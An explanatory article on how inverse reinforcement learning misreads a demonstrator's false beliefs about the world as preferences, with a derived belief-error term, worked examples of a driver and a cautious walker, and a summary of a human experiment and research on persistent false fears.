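# How false beliefs about the world are misread as preferences by inverse reinforcement learning

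## What inverse reinforcement learning assumes about the demonstrator's beliefs

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical measure of how good each state or action is, and looks for behaviour that maximises the total reward. In IRL, an algorithm called the learner starts with the behaviour of a demonstrator, the person or simulated agent being observed, and looks for a reward that would explain that behaviour.

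Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to machine learning in 2000. By then, economists had spent more than a decade on dynamic discrete choice, a closely related method that infers preferences from series of decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest real-world use of IRL that they know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of how people trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery when choosing a route. The model's recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

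The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour is transfer, which means using the inferred reward to plan in a place or task other than the one observed. For example, a learner that has inferred a driver's preference for short trips can use it to plan routes on roads the driver never drove, where copied habits are of little use.

A demonstrator's behaviour depends on both what they want and what they expect each action to bring about. Someone may avoid a road because they dislike it or because they wrongly expect a jam on it, and the two look the same from outside. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that the demonstrator's expectations are correct, so they misread the effects of a false expectation as part of the reward. A few lines of algebra give the exact size of the resulting error in the inferred reward.

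### A drive home as a decision problem

A driver on the way home reaches a junction. One road crosses a drawbridge and takes five minutes, and the other is a ring road that takes ten. Sometimes the bridge is raised for a boat, and a driver who chose that road sits in a queue for twenty minutes.

IRL treats the driver's problem as a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty. The *states* s are the places the driver can be: the junction, the queue and home. The *actions* a are the choices available in each state. The *dynamics* P(s'|s,a) give the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s'. The bridge is actually up one time in ten, so choosing it leads to the queue with probability 0.1 and straight home with probability 0.9. The *reward* r(s,a) is −1 for every five minutes spent, so the bridge gets −1, the ring road −2 and the wait −4.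 A *discount* γ between 0 and 1, here 0.9 per step, makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The *value* V(s) is the total discounted reward the driver can expect from state s, and Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the driver takes action a first.

A driver who queued at a drawbridge twice last month now believes that it is up half the time. The probabilities that a demonstrator like this driver plans with are the believed dynamics, P_H, which may differ from the true dynamics, P. Papers also call the believed dynamics "internal dynamics".

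### From reward to behaviour, and back

People do not choose the best action every time, so IRL usually assumes a noisily rational demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Three equations describe such a person:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) )

The first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. The first two lines are the soft Bellman equations, called "soft" because the log of the summed exponentials is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, notes that it is at least the best action's value and exceeds it by at most the log of the number of actions. Kang also proves that two different explanations of the noise lead to the same equations. In the economists' explanation, the person always picks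 the best option but reacts to passing influences that the observer cannot see, while in the machine-learning explanation, the person gets a bonus for keeping choices random. Some authors, including Skalse and Abate (2024) in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use the name "Boltzmann-rational" for a variant with the plain maximum in the second line. The argument below also holds for that variant.

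In the driver's case, the queue has value −4 and home has value 0. A driver with correct beliefs would value the bridge at −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (−4) = −1.36 and the ring road at −2, and would take the bridge 65% of the time. With the false belief, the driver values the bridge at −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (−4) = −2.8 and takes it 31% of the time.

Maximum-entropy IRL is the standard family of methods for running these equations backwards. It usually describes each action by a few features, such as minutes driven or minutes waited, and takes the reward to be a weighted sum of them. The unknowns are the weights. Many rewards would explain the same choices, and the method's way of settling on one, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, is to match the demonstrator's expected features while keeping the entropy, or randomness, as high as possible. Rawat and Rust lay out the loop:

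1. Start with a guess at the weights and solve the soft Bellman equations for the policy they imply (the backward pass).
2. Work out how much of each feature that policy would accumulate (the forward pass).
3. Raise the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulated more of than the model did, lower the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulated less of, and repeat until the totals agree.

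The weights at which the loop stops are also the ones that make the observed choices most likely.

### The matched-dynamics assumption

The backward pass simulates the demonstrator's planning, which requires transition probabilities. Standard methods use the true ones, which assumes that the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are correct (P_H = P). This is called the matched-dynamics assumption. The forward pass also uses transition probabilities, but the true ones are correct there because the driver's beliefs don't affect when boats come and go.

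Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, pointed out that a wrong transition model can make the reward estimate wrong. They formulated a version of the problem in which the agent's reward, the agent's belief about the dynamics, and the real dynamics are three separate unknowns. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, observed that most existing algorithms assume the agent's belief matches the real dynamics, and therefore learn incorrect rewards from people who act sensibly on mistaken beliefs about the world. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong identifying assumption.

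Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the demonstrator knows the true transition probabilities, because behaviour alone gives too little information to determine both beliefs and reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, a complete record of someone's behaviour gives 30 independent numbers, while a table of believed transition probabilities has 400 entries, and the reward must be inferred too. Researchers therefore have to fix something in advance, and occasionally they can fix the reward instead of the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite work on professional tennis servers, who plausibly want only to win the game, so economists could hold the reward fixed and solve for the players' beliefs about where to serve.

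A related problem arises when the demonstrator's beliefs are correct but the learner acts in a different environment. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) describes an expert and a learner who share a reward and differ only in the dynamics of their environments. The expert's model is true of the expert's own environment, whereas a demonstrator with a false belief acts on dynamics that don't hold in any environment.

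### Deriving the belief-error term

If the demonstrator plans with P_H, but the learner fits a reward under P and can assign any reward to each state-action pair, what reward does the learner find?

The demonstrator's values satisfy

Q_H(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P_H(s'|s,a) V_H(s')

with V_H(s) = log Σ exp Q_H(s,a), and the observed policy is exp(Q_H − V_H). To reproduce that policy, the learner needs a reward r̂ whose own values lead to the same choices. The simplest way is for the learner's Q to equal Q_H exactly. The learner's V then equals V_H automatically, because the step from Q to V involves no dynamics. The soft Bellman equation under the true dynamics now reads

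Q_H(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_H(s').

Both equations have the same left-hand side. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for r̂ gives

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ (P_H − P)(s'|s,a) V_H(s').

The last part is the belief-error term, the amount that a false belief adds to the inferred reward. Both Kang and Herman et al. show that each round of the soft Bellman update multiplies any discrepancy by at most γ, so the equations have exactly one solution for a given reward and given dynamics. The equations for r̂ therefore have no other solution with different behaviour, and r̂ reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

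For the driver, the term at the junction is 0.9 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (−4) = −1.44, and home contributes nothing because its value is 0. The learner therefore infers a reward of −2.44 for taking the bridge instead of the true −1, as if the driver knew the true odds and disliked the bridge. Under the true dynamics, this reward gives the bridge a value of −2.44 − 0.36 = −2.8, the same value the driver assigned to it.

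That is one solution among many. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for any policy that gives every action some chance, and any value function one cares to pick, exactly one reward produces both. Picking V_H gives the r̂ above. Picking V_H + Φ instead, where Φ is any function of the state, gives

r̂(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) Φ(s').

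This change is potential shaping. It is invisible in behaviour because it adds the same Φ(s) to Q for every action in a state, and a choice depends only on the differences between actions. Kang also states the converse, that two rewards that lead to the same policy under the same dynamics must differ by potential shaping. This result goes back to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite to very general state and action spaces, except that the rewards may also differ in situations that never come up. If the reward may also depend on the next state, Skalse and Abate add one more invisible change, which moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same. More data of the same kind does not help tell these rewards apart, because shaping does not change the likelihood, as *Inverse Reinforcement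 Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out.

So the learner may return a different-looking reward for the same driver. If Φ is −16 in the queue and 0 elsewhere, the reward for the bridge returns to its true value of −1, and the reward for waiting drops from −4 to −20. The driver then seems to have nothing against the bridge and to dislike queues five times as much as they really do. Both inferred rewards imply the same behaviour today, but almost all their other implications differ. The last two columns of the table below are for drivers who know how often the bridge is up.

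| Reward | Bridge | Ring road | Waiting | Bridge use today | If the bridge were never up | If it were up half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | −2 | −4 | 31% | 73% | 31% |
| Inferred, error on the bridge | −2.44 | −2 | −4 | 31% | 39% | 10% |
| Inferred, error on waiting | −1 | −2 | −20 | 31% | 73% | 0.03% |

Rawat and Rust stress that rewards that are equivalent under one set of dynamics predict different behaviour under another, which explains the last columns. For the same reason, a good fit is only weak evidence that the inferred reward is correct. They mention an early application that correctly predicted nearly 80% of Pittsburgh taxi drivers' held-out routes, but a reward that incorporates a false belief can predict routes in the same city just as well as the true reward.

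Shaping can redistribute the driver's error but cannot remove it. If it could, the true reward would produce the observed behaviour under the true dynamics, but it gives 65% rather than 31%. The same reasoning gives a test for any false belief. If correcting the belief would change behaviour, the inferred reward is wrong and no choice of Φ can fix it. Otherwise, the belief adds nothing to the ambiguity that IRL already has.

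One known remedy for the shaping problem is to observe the demonstrator in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics determine the reward up to a constant, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops algorithms for choosing which dynamics to observe when demonstrations are hard to obtain. But the proof assumes that the learner knows the dynamics the demonstrator plans with in both environments. Suppose the city replaces the drawbridge with a fixed one, the driver knows it, and bridge use rises to 73%. Of the two inferred rewards in the table, only the one with the error on waiting fits both periods, so the second environment leads the learner to settle on a wrong reward.

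### What the term depends on

When a demonstrator overestimates the chance of an outcome they regard as bad, they appear to dislike whatever action they think leads to it. A walker who wrongly expects a ledge to crumble appears to dislike the ledge. If the driver's numbers are swapped, so that the bridge is really up half the time but the driver believes it is up one time in ten, the term becomes +1.44 and the driver appears to like drawbridges.

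*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a learner misreads a false belief as a preference. The learner infers rewards from a person's choices between short paths. The person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, but wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. The person therefore prefers the path leading left. A learner that has the correct map, and assumes the person has it too, infers a large reward at the left end of the grid, where there is nothing.

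With two possible outcomes, the size of the term is the discount times the error in probability times the difference in value between the outcomes. For the driver, that is 0.9 × 0.4 × 4. A small error about something terrible can therefore produce a larger term than a huge error about something that hardly matters. Only differences in value count, because P_H and P both sum to one, so any constant added to V_H cancels. Skalse and Abate have a pessimistic theorem about the worst case.

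The values in the term are also the demonstrator's own, V_H, and they depend on the demonstrator's goal that day. A driver with a fear of heights dislikes the bridge on every trip, but the apparent dislike caused by a false belief about boats changes with the purpose of the trip. If the same driver is heading for the airport, a wait is worth −12 because of the flight, and the belief-error term triples to −4.32. If the driver has a free afternoon and likes watching ships, the queue is worth +4, and the same belief adds +1.44, so the driver appears to like the bridge.

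A learner that inferred −1.44 from the commute and applied it to the airport run and the free afternoon would mispredict both, even if it were given the exact value of waiting on each. It would predict that the driver takes the bridge 18% of the time on the airport run, when the real figure is about 1%, and 48% of the time on the free afternoon, when the real figure is 94%.

### When the reward has no room for the error

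So far, the learner could assign any reward to any state-action pair. Practical methods rarely allow this, and often restrict the reward to depend on the state alone or on a handful of features. The belief-error term depends on both state and action, in a pattern set by where the demonstrator is wrong, and there is no reason to expect it to have the form the learner permits. By Cao and colleagues' count, behaviour over n states and k actions fixes n(k − 1) independent numbers, while a reward on states alone has only n. With three or more actions per state, an exact fit to behaviour based on false beliefs would therefore usually be a coincidence.

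Suppose the learner is given the driver's penalty for a minute of driving and has to estimate only the weight on a minute of waiting. From the drawbridge alone, it infers that waiting is five times as bad as it really is, as in the third row of the table. Now add a second junction to the driver's usual rounds, with the same travel times but a level crossing in place of the drawbridge. The barrier is down one time in ten, the driver knows this, and the driver takes the short way 65% of the time. The learner has to fit both junctions with one weight. If the driver meets them equally often, the estimate settles at about three times the true penalty for waiting and predicts that the driver takes the short way 48% of the time at each junction, which is wrong for both. The false belief about the drawbridge therefore also distorts the prediction for the crossing, where the driver's belief is correct.

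A misfit like that is at least a sign that some assumption has failed, though not which one. Often there is no misfit. Step 3 of the maximum-entropy loop lowers the weight of any feature that the demonstrator accumulates less of than the model does, and a driver who avoids the bridge accumulates less of everything found on it. If the weights on driving and waiting are already fixed, and the only free feature is a view of the water, that feature takes the whole −1.44 and the fit is perfect. The learned reward then describes a driver who dislikes river views, and a route planner that uses it will steer the driver away from waterfront roads in other towns.

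## A safe path believed to be dangerous

A walker wants to reach a hut on the far side of a hill. Arriving is worth 10 and each step costs 1. One route follows a ledge and takes 4 steps, and the other is a detour of 8 steps through the woods, so the ledge route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the detour 10 − 8 = 2. The ledge is solid rock and nobody falls off it. The walker, though, believes that one crossing in ten ends in a fall, which would make the whole trip worth −100. (There is no discounting in this example, to keep the arithmetic short.)

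With that belief, the walker values the ledge route at 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−100) = −4.6 and the detour at 2. For a noisily rational walker, the difference of 6.6 is the log-odds of taking the detour. The odds are e^6.6, or about 735 to 1, so the walker crosses the ledge about once in 736 trips. A walker who knew that the ledge was safe would cross it 98% of the time.

The learner has a correct map, on which the ledge is safe, and assumes that the walker has the same one. It observes the walker taking twice as many steps as necessary on almost every trip. Random error can't account for this, because even a walker who tossed a coin would take the ledge half the time. The learner therefore has to explain the detour with the reward, and its explanation depends on which features it can weight.

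### What the learner infers

Suppose the learner is given the values of the hut and a step, and has one free weight, w, for being on the ledge. It reproduces the walker's choices when 2 − (6 + w) = 6.6, so w = −10.6. The belief-error term gives the same figure, because the walker overestimates the risk by 0.1 and a fall is 106 worse than a safe crossing. The inferred reward describes a person who dislikes ledges themselves enough to walk ten extra steps to avoid one, and it omits the fear of falling that caused the behaviour.

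Without the ledge feature, the learner can only fit a weight on steps. Both routes end at the hut, so the hut's value cancels out and the routes differ only in the detour's four extra steps. Those four steps have to be worth 6.6 together, or +1.65 each. The learner therefore infers that the walker likes walking, although the walker dislikes every step. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) describes the same mistake, in which users avoid a safe shortcut that they wrongly think is dangerous and the agent learns that they prefer longer paths.

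More data can lead to a compromise that is wrong everywhere, as it did when the driver's rounds included a level crossing. Suppose the walker also makes an equal number of trips through a meadow with no ledge, where the choice is again between 4 steps and 8. The walker takes the short way on 98% of these trips. The best single weight on steps is then almost exactly zero, so the learner infers that the walker doesn't care about distance and predicts an even split in both places.

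In the next version, the true risk of a fall from the ledge is 1%, but the walker still believes it is 10%. The learner is given the true risk and has to infer the penalty C for a fall. Solving 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × C = −4.6 gives C = 1,054, while the walker's actual penalty is 100. For a true risk p, the inferred penalty is 10.6/p − 6, so the safer the ledge is, the larger the inferred penalty. At a true risk of one in a thousand, it is 10,594. If there is no risk at all, a learner that can adjust only this penalty can't explain the detour.

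A learner may also conclude that the ledge is off limits. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) takes the reward as known and infers hard constraints, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator has to avoid altogether. The method first estimates how likely a noisily rational person would be to take each route if nothing were off limits. It then chooses the constraint that rules out as much of that probability as possible without ruling out any route the demonstrator took. For the walker, the model predicts that the ledge would be used on 98% of trips. Forbidding it makes each observed detour about 56 times as likely, so the method would forbid it. A single crossing in the data would prevent that conclusion, but if the walker crosses only once in 736 trips, the data will usually contain no crossings.

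Scobee and Sastry designed the method for real restrictions, such as speed limits, and tried it on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. Inferring a constraint makes sense in those cases. But people who wrongly believed there was an obstacle would take the same path, and the method would infer a constraint there too.

### Taking the inferred reward to other paths

All of these rewards, apart from the compromise in the meadow, fit the walker's behaviour at the ledge perfectly or almost perfectly. They lead to different plans when a robot uses them somewhere else. The robot in this example knows the true risks everywhere and always picks the route with the highest value.

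With the ledge penalty of 10.6, the robot values a safe 4-step ledge at −4.6. If the only other route takes 14 steps, the robot values it at −4 and takes it. By the walker's real reward, the ledge is worth 6 and the long route −4, so the robot loses 10 by avoiding the ledge, as much as the hut is worth.

The robot does what the walker would have done when it takes the long way, but that defeats the purpose of inferring a reward. The robot has the information that the ledge is safe, and a correct reward would let it use that information for the walker's benefit. If a friend later talks the walker out of the fear, the penalty will remain, and the robot will keep avoiding ledges until someone retrains it.

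On a ledge that really is dangerous, the robot counts the danger twice. Suppose one crossing in ten ends in a fall. The true value of the ledge route is then −4.6, and a sensible person would accept a detour of up to 14 steps to avoid it. The robot also calculates −4.6 from the true risk and penalty of falling, but then subtracts the inferred dislike of ledges, which came from an imagined risk of falling. Its total is −15.2, and it will walk up to 25 steps to stay off the ledge. Because the danger is real, the robot's caution looks reasonable, which makes the error harder for an observer to notice.

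The inflated penalty for a fall, by contrast, does no harm on a perfectly safe ledge, because the robot multiplies it by a risk of zero. On the ledge with a real 10% risk, it lowers the route's value to −100, so the robot accepts a detour of up to 109 steps. The robot also applies the inflated penalty wherever else a person might fall, such as on a staircase or a ladder, even where the walker judges the risk correctly.

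| Reward the robot uses | Longest detour it takes around a safe 4-step ledge | Longest detour if the ledge has a real 10% risk | Choice between 4 and 8 steps in a meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | None | 14 steps | 4 |
| Ledge penalty of 10.6 | 14 steps | 25 steps | 4 |
| +1.65 for each step | No limit | No limit | 8 |
| Fall cost of 1,054 | None | 109 steps | 4 |
| Ledge forbidden | No limit | No limit | 4 |

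The positive weight on steps is the worst of these, since it makes the robot dawdle everywhere. If the trip ends at the hut, a robot that gets a reward of 1.65 for every step maximizes its total by never arriving. This weight is also the easiest to catch, because anyone who watches the robot for a minute will see that something is wrong, whereas a robot that only avoids ledges looks prudent.

### When a false fear does little damage

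Some pessimistic demonstrators mislead a learner less badly. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) simulated an "underconfident" demonstrator on 14-by-14 grids, where seven squares carried rewards or penalties and any move could slip sideways. The demonstrator planned as if the most likely result of each move were less likely than it was, so it took detours around penalties it would probably never have hit.

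Shah and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to several learners and measured how much true reward a robot could collect by planning with the reward each learner had inferred. The demonstrator's false fear made no measurable difference. When the demonstrator was noisily rational and the learner modeled it that way, the robot collected 91.3% of the maximum after learning from the underconfident demonstrator and 90.7% after learning from one with correct beliefs. When the demonstrator was noise-free and the learner assumed perfect planning, the robot collected 88.0% and 87.3%, respectively.

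The likely reason is how these grids give reward. In discussing why the assumption of perfect planning often did well, Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, and a robot that knows the location can go there and stay. An overcautious route still ends in the right place. Likewise, the walker's behaviour never misleads a learner about where the hut is if the learner has the ledge penalty. The robot loses only the extra steps, which would matter little if the hut were worth 1,000 instead of 10.

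The simulated pessimism also covered the whole grid, whereas the walker is wrong about one place and imagines a catastrophe there. So the 91% is good evidence that general overcaution can be harmless when the destination is what matters, but weaker evidence about a specific fear. The score also came from planning in the grid where the demonstrations took place, so it does not measure what happens when a robot takes an inferred aversion somewhere new.

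### An experiment with stable and slippery ground

The walker's numbers depend on the psychological assumption that people's beliefs about danger affect the behaviour or feedback from which a learner infers their reward. According to Shaheen and colleagues, researchers had mostly taken this for granted in sequential decision tasks. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025), the closest earlier study they know of, examined beliefs about what a robot can do. Shaheen and colleagues wanted to change people's beliefs about the ground while keeping the goal fixed, and see whether the feedback changed.

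They ran a randomised experiment with 211 participants, most of them undergraduates at Arizona State University. Each participant helped plan routes for a character called Elfie the Elf, who wants to fetch a cookie without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps was a grid of 6 by 12 tiles with 12 to 25 holes, and the start and the cookie were in opposite corners of the same row. The rewards were the same as in the ledge example: 10 for the cookie, −1 for a step and −100 for a hole.

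For each map, the researchers computed the best way to behave under two sets of dynamics. On stable ground, Elfie always goes where she means to, so the best route can run right along the edge of a hole. On slippery ground, she has a one-in-three chance of sliding towards a hole from any tile next to it, and the best route keeps well away. The researchers chose maps on which the two routes matched for the first three steps and then diverged widely, so that a participant's preferred route would show whether they thought the ground was stable or slippery.

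Participants first saw pictures of both dry grass and ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to grass maps or ice maps. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely Elfie was to slip when following a plan near the edge and one away from it, and drew some routes themselves. The ratings and routes served as a baseline for each person's initial beliefs and habits.

The researchers then manipulated participants' beliefs about the cliff edges with a message headed "We have received more information!" Half of the participants read that the ground was stable and that cliff edges were completely safe. The other half read that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Both versions said that tiles away from the cliffs were always safe. They described the ground and gave no advice about routes, because participants told to take the long way might simply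 have obeyed. Afterwards, everyone rated the danger of the edge plan again.

With their new beliefs in place, the participants gave feedback in three games, in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

- In the comparison game they chose between two routes, one based on the solution for stable ground and one on the solution for slippery ground.
- In the correction game they dragged points on a planned route to change it. Three of the five planned routes clashed with the scenery, so that participants couldn't just accept everything.
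- In the off game they could stop Elfie by placing up to five obstacles on her route, and she would replan from there. This is a version of the off-switch feedback that researchers use to study when people interrupt a robot.

Elfie never carried out any of the plans, because watching her slip or cross safely could have changed participants' beliefs partway through the study.

To compare the games, the researchers converted each participant's feedback into the same kind of score. They measured how far the participant's routes were from those suited to stable ground and from those suited to slippery ground, using a distance measure that tolerates differences in pace. A high score means that the participant steered Elfie as if the ground were slippery.

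### From instructions to beliefs to feedback

The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether beliefs were responsible for any difference in feedback between the two groups, because the difference alone would not have shown this. Mediation analysis splits the effect of a treatment into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Here the treatment is the instruction and the intermediate variable is the second danger rating.

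The first regression estimates how much the instruction changed the danger rating (path a). The second estimates how the rating predicts feedback among people who received the same instruction (path b), and how much the instruction affects feedback when the rating is held constant (the direct effect). Multiplying a by b gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the instruction's effect on feedback that occurs through beliefs. The researchers estimated its margin of error from the spread of the products of 20,000 pairs of plausible values for a and b. All figures below control for the baseline measures, and the ratings and feedback scores are in standard deviations.

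| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to danger rating (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Danger rating to feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect of the instruction | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The minus signs mean that the stable-ground text lowered the perceived danger and moved feedback towards the short routes along the edges. The part of the shift that came through beliefs was about 0.6 standard deviations on the grass maps and about a third of a standard deviation on the ice maps. Neither interval includes zero. The effect looks smaller on ice, but the difference may be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.641 to 0.102.

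The type of feedback made no detectable difference to any of these paths. This suggests that collecting corrections instead of comparisons, or observing when people use the off switch, may not avoid the problem. With 211 people, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the three types respond equally, but the analysis would have had a fair chance of detecting a type that was unaffected by beliefs.

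So the experiment supports the step that the ledge calculation depends on. People with the same stated goal, looking at the same kinds of maps, gave different feedback because they had different beliefs about the ground. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the evidence that the instructions affected both beliefs and feedback is very strong. The evidence linking danger ratings to feedback is weaker because the researchers could not assign the ratings at random. That link is a correlation, adjusted for where each person started, and other differences between people may explain part of it.

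The direct effect is close to half of the total effect on the grass maps and about two thirds on the ice maps. It should be zero if the instruction worked only by changing beliefs and the rating measured those beliefs perfectly. The instruction may still have worked only through beliefs, because a single five-point rating is a crude measure of what someone believes about a whole landscape, and any change in belief it misses is counted in the direct effect. Some participants may also have taken the text as a hint about what the researchers wanted, despite the careful wording.

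A third, more awkward possibility is that the instructions slightly changed the reward, which the design was meant to hold fixed. The slippery text began with "BE CAREFUL!" and the stable one with "Relax", and a warning in capitals may make people mind a fall more, as well as expect one. Shaheen and colleagues also raise the possible confound that planning a route may be harder through dangerous ground than through safe ground.

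The researchers didn't fit a reward to the feedback, so they didn't measure how wrong a learner would have been. The belief-error term gives a rough estimate. If a participant believed there was a one-in-three chance of slipping and the learner assumed stable ground, the learner would infer a penalty of about 30 for every step along an edge, three times the reward for the cookie. But participants gave ratings from 1 to 5, which don't translate into probabilities, and the text never mentioned a one-in-three chance. The instructions were also blunter than most real misconceptions, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone slightly too nervous about a robot on a wet floor may shift their feedback much less.

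### Would watching the robot correct the belief?

One objection is that people outside the laboratory see what happens. A person who wrongly thinks the ledge is dangerous will watch the robot cross it without falling and stop being afraid. Their later feedback will reflect the true dynamics, so the distortion should fade without anyone having to model beliefs.

Shaheen and colleagues answer that a cautious person may never let the robot attempt the crossing, and so never see whether it succeeds. In the walker's case, avoiding the ledge can keep the false belief from being corrected for years. Suppose the walker holds the 10% belief about as firmly as someone who has seen one fall in ten crossings, and adds each new crossing to the tally. After 17 safe crossings, the estimated risk is down to 3.7%, and the walker begins to prefer the ledge. Someone made to cross once a day would reach that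 point in under three weeks. But a walker who is free to choose crosses so rarely that, at one trip a day, the first crossing comes after two years on average and the 17th after more than three and a half.

A robot that learns from this walker can also remove the other source of evidence that the ledge is safe. The learner infers from the walker's avoidance that the walker dislikes ledges, so the robot avoids them too, and the walker never sees it cross safely. Shaheen and colleagues make a related point about interactive methods, in which a person and a robot work together and the robot keeps updating its idea of what the person wants. Working together can bring the two closer, but if the person steadily avoids some state out of a false fear, and the method cannot represent that fear, the robot may still mistake the avoidance for a preference.

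Psychologists and economists have long studied this trap as the hot stove effect, a name taken from a remark by Mark Twain. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* retells his story of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on one again, not even a cold one. The effect occurs because people who underrate an option avoid it and so don't discover their mistake, whereas those who overrate it keep trying it and find out.

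People can keep underestimating an option even if they don't avoid it completely. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), people try an option twice, then ten more times if the average result was good but only once more if it was bad. The option's true average is zero, yet 59% of these people end up with a negative average, and the mean of all their averages is about 0.14 standard deviations too low. This happens because one more observation dilutes a bad start less than ten more dilute a good one. Their reasoning is sound, except perhaps that they ignore how their samples were collected. Denrell notes that the resulting behaviour looks like risk aversion, and a reward learner would tend to infer risk aversion too.

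Better reasoning helps less than one might expect. Meacham and Bergstrom (2016), in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, imagined foxes digging in burrows that hold either a rabbit or a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good country, where digging is worth the risk, and three quarters in bad country, where it isn't. Each fox starts out believing that the two kinds of country are equally likely, and can learn which kind it is in only by digging. Meacham and Bergstrom computed the best possible strategy, which weighs the value of information against the risk of a badger, and gave it to every fox.

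After 20 burrows, 11.1% of the foxes in good country wrongly believed that they were probably in bad country. Most of them had met a few badgers early on and given up. Only 0.2% of the foxes in bad country made the opposite mistake. With a more hopeful strategy, fewer foxes would have ended up with a false fear, but they would have met enough extra badgers to be worse off overall. Sensible learning therefore produces some false fears, and we should expect an inverse reinforcement learner to encounter them even when its demonstrators are ideal.

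Pooling many people's behaviour may not cancel out these errors, because false fears and false confidence may not be equally common or equally durable. Denrell proves that when people update their beliefs by the rules of probability, their average belief is correct, but most individuals still end up too pessimistic if good early results lead to more sampling (he shows this for normally distributed payoffs and prior beliefs). When people instead average what they have seen, even the average belief is too low. A learner can therefore infer from many demonstrators a dislike that almost none of them has.

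How well real people correct such a false belief depends on the situation. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris et al., 2026), participants drew balls from two bags with identical contents. A rigged first phase of 16 draws made one bag look better, and participants then made 84 draws from whichever bag they liked. Among the 300 people playing for gains, the false belief shrank until it was indistinguishable from zero. Among the 301 trying to avoid losses, the belief disappeared when losses were frequent. When losses were rare, participants first thought the bags differed by about 9 percentage points and still thought they differed by 7 at the end.

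A rare loss most resembles the ledge, so this result gives some support to Shaheen and colleagues' reply. But the error was only 7 points, and it survived even though participants were still choosing the unfavoured bag about 40% of the time. The experiment shows that a mild bias can survive a good deal of contrary evidence, but it didn't test how long a strong fear lasts when someone avoids the evidence almost entirely, as the walker does.

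The objection has some merit when people see the results of choices they didn't make. *The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) studied "learning traps", false beliefs that remain stable through long experience. In one of its experiments, as summarised in a discussant's slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), participants repeatedly decided whether to open packages. They lost a point for opening a package with a certain combination of two features, gained a point for opening any other, and got nothing for leaving a package closed. Participants who saw only the contents of packages they opened tended to settle on a rule that used one feature, and so avoided some good packages. Those who saw the contents of every package learned to use both features. The walker could get similar information by watching other people cross the ledge, or by watching a robot that somebody else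 controls.

Even then, people don't weigh all evidence equally. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports two experiments with 20 participants each. In the first, participants saw only the result of the option they chose, and in the second they also saw the result of the option they rejected. They tended to discount results that suggested they had chosen wrongly. Similarly, a walker who has taken the detour for years and now sees someone stroll along the ledge might put it down to good boots or luck. People who take partial precautions may also give those precautions some of the credit when the expected harm doesn't happen. *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, which let participants choose how much to protect themselves, suggests this as one possible explanation for not finding a predicted difference between groups, so it remains a conjecture.

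Avoidance can continue after the fear has gone. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) found that people trained to avoid something unpleasant kept avoiding it after their fear was removed, when doing so took little effort. A walker might likewise know that the ledge is safe and still take the detour out of habit. The learner would still infer that the walker dislikes the ledge, and correcting its model of the walker's beliefs would no longer help, because those beliefs are now true.

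## A dangerous path believed to be safe

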